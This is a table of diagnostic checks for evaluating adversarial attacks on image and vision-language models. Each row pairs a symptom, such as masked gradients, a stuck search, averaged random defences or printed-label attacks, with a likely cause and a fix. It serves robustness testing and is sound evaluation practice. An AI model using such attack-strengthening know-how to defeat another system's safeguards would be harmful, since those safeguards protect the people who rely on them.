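| A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step one | The longer search is getting stuck | Use more random starts, other step sizes and higher precision |
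| Images made against another model do more damage than attacks with full access | Masked gradients | Approximate the gradient, or search without it |
| The attack still fails when the budget is unlimited | The attack isn't working properly | Raise ε to the full range; every image should fail |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses | Masked gradients | Try 100,000 or more random changes within the budget |
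| A larger budget brings no more successes | The search is getting stuck | Plot accuracy against ε |
| A random defence fails once the attacker averages | The first attack fitted particular random draws | Draw new samples at every step |
| Few attacks succeed, but captions are poor | The model is making little use of the image | Score the answers to the same attacked images |
| No attack succeeds in a small test | Too few attempts | Give an interval, and add images and targets |
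| A model trained on clean images does equally well | Extra training caused the gain | Compare both with the starting model, over several runs |
| Printed labels fail but handwritten ones work | The model learned the template | Photograph real labels |
| Attacked images are easier than clean ones | The alteration gives away the answer | Ask open-ended questions |
| The hardest edits nearly always "succeed" | The edits changed the right answer | Have people answer without seeing the stored answer |
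| Genuine notices or true labels cause errors | The model learned to distrust anything that resembles an attack | Test unaltered look-alikes |
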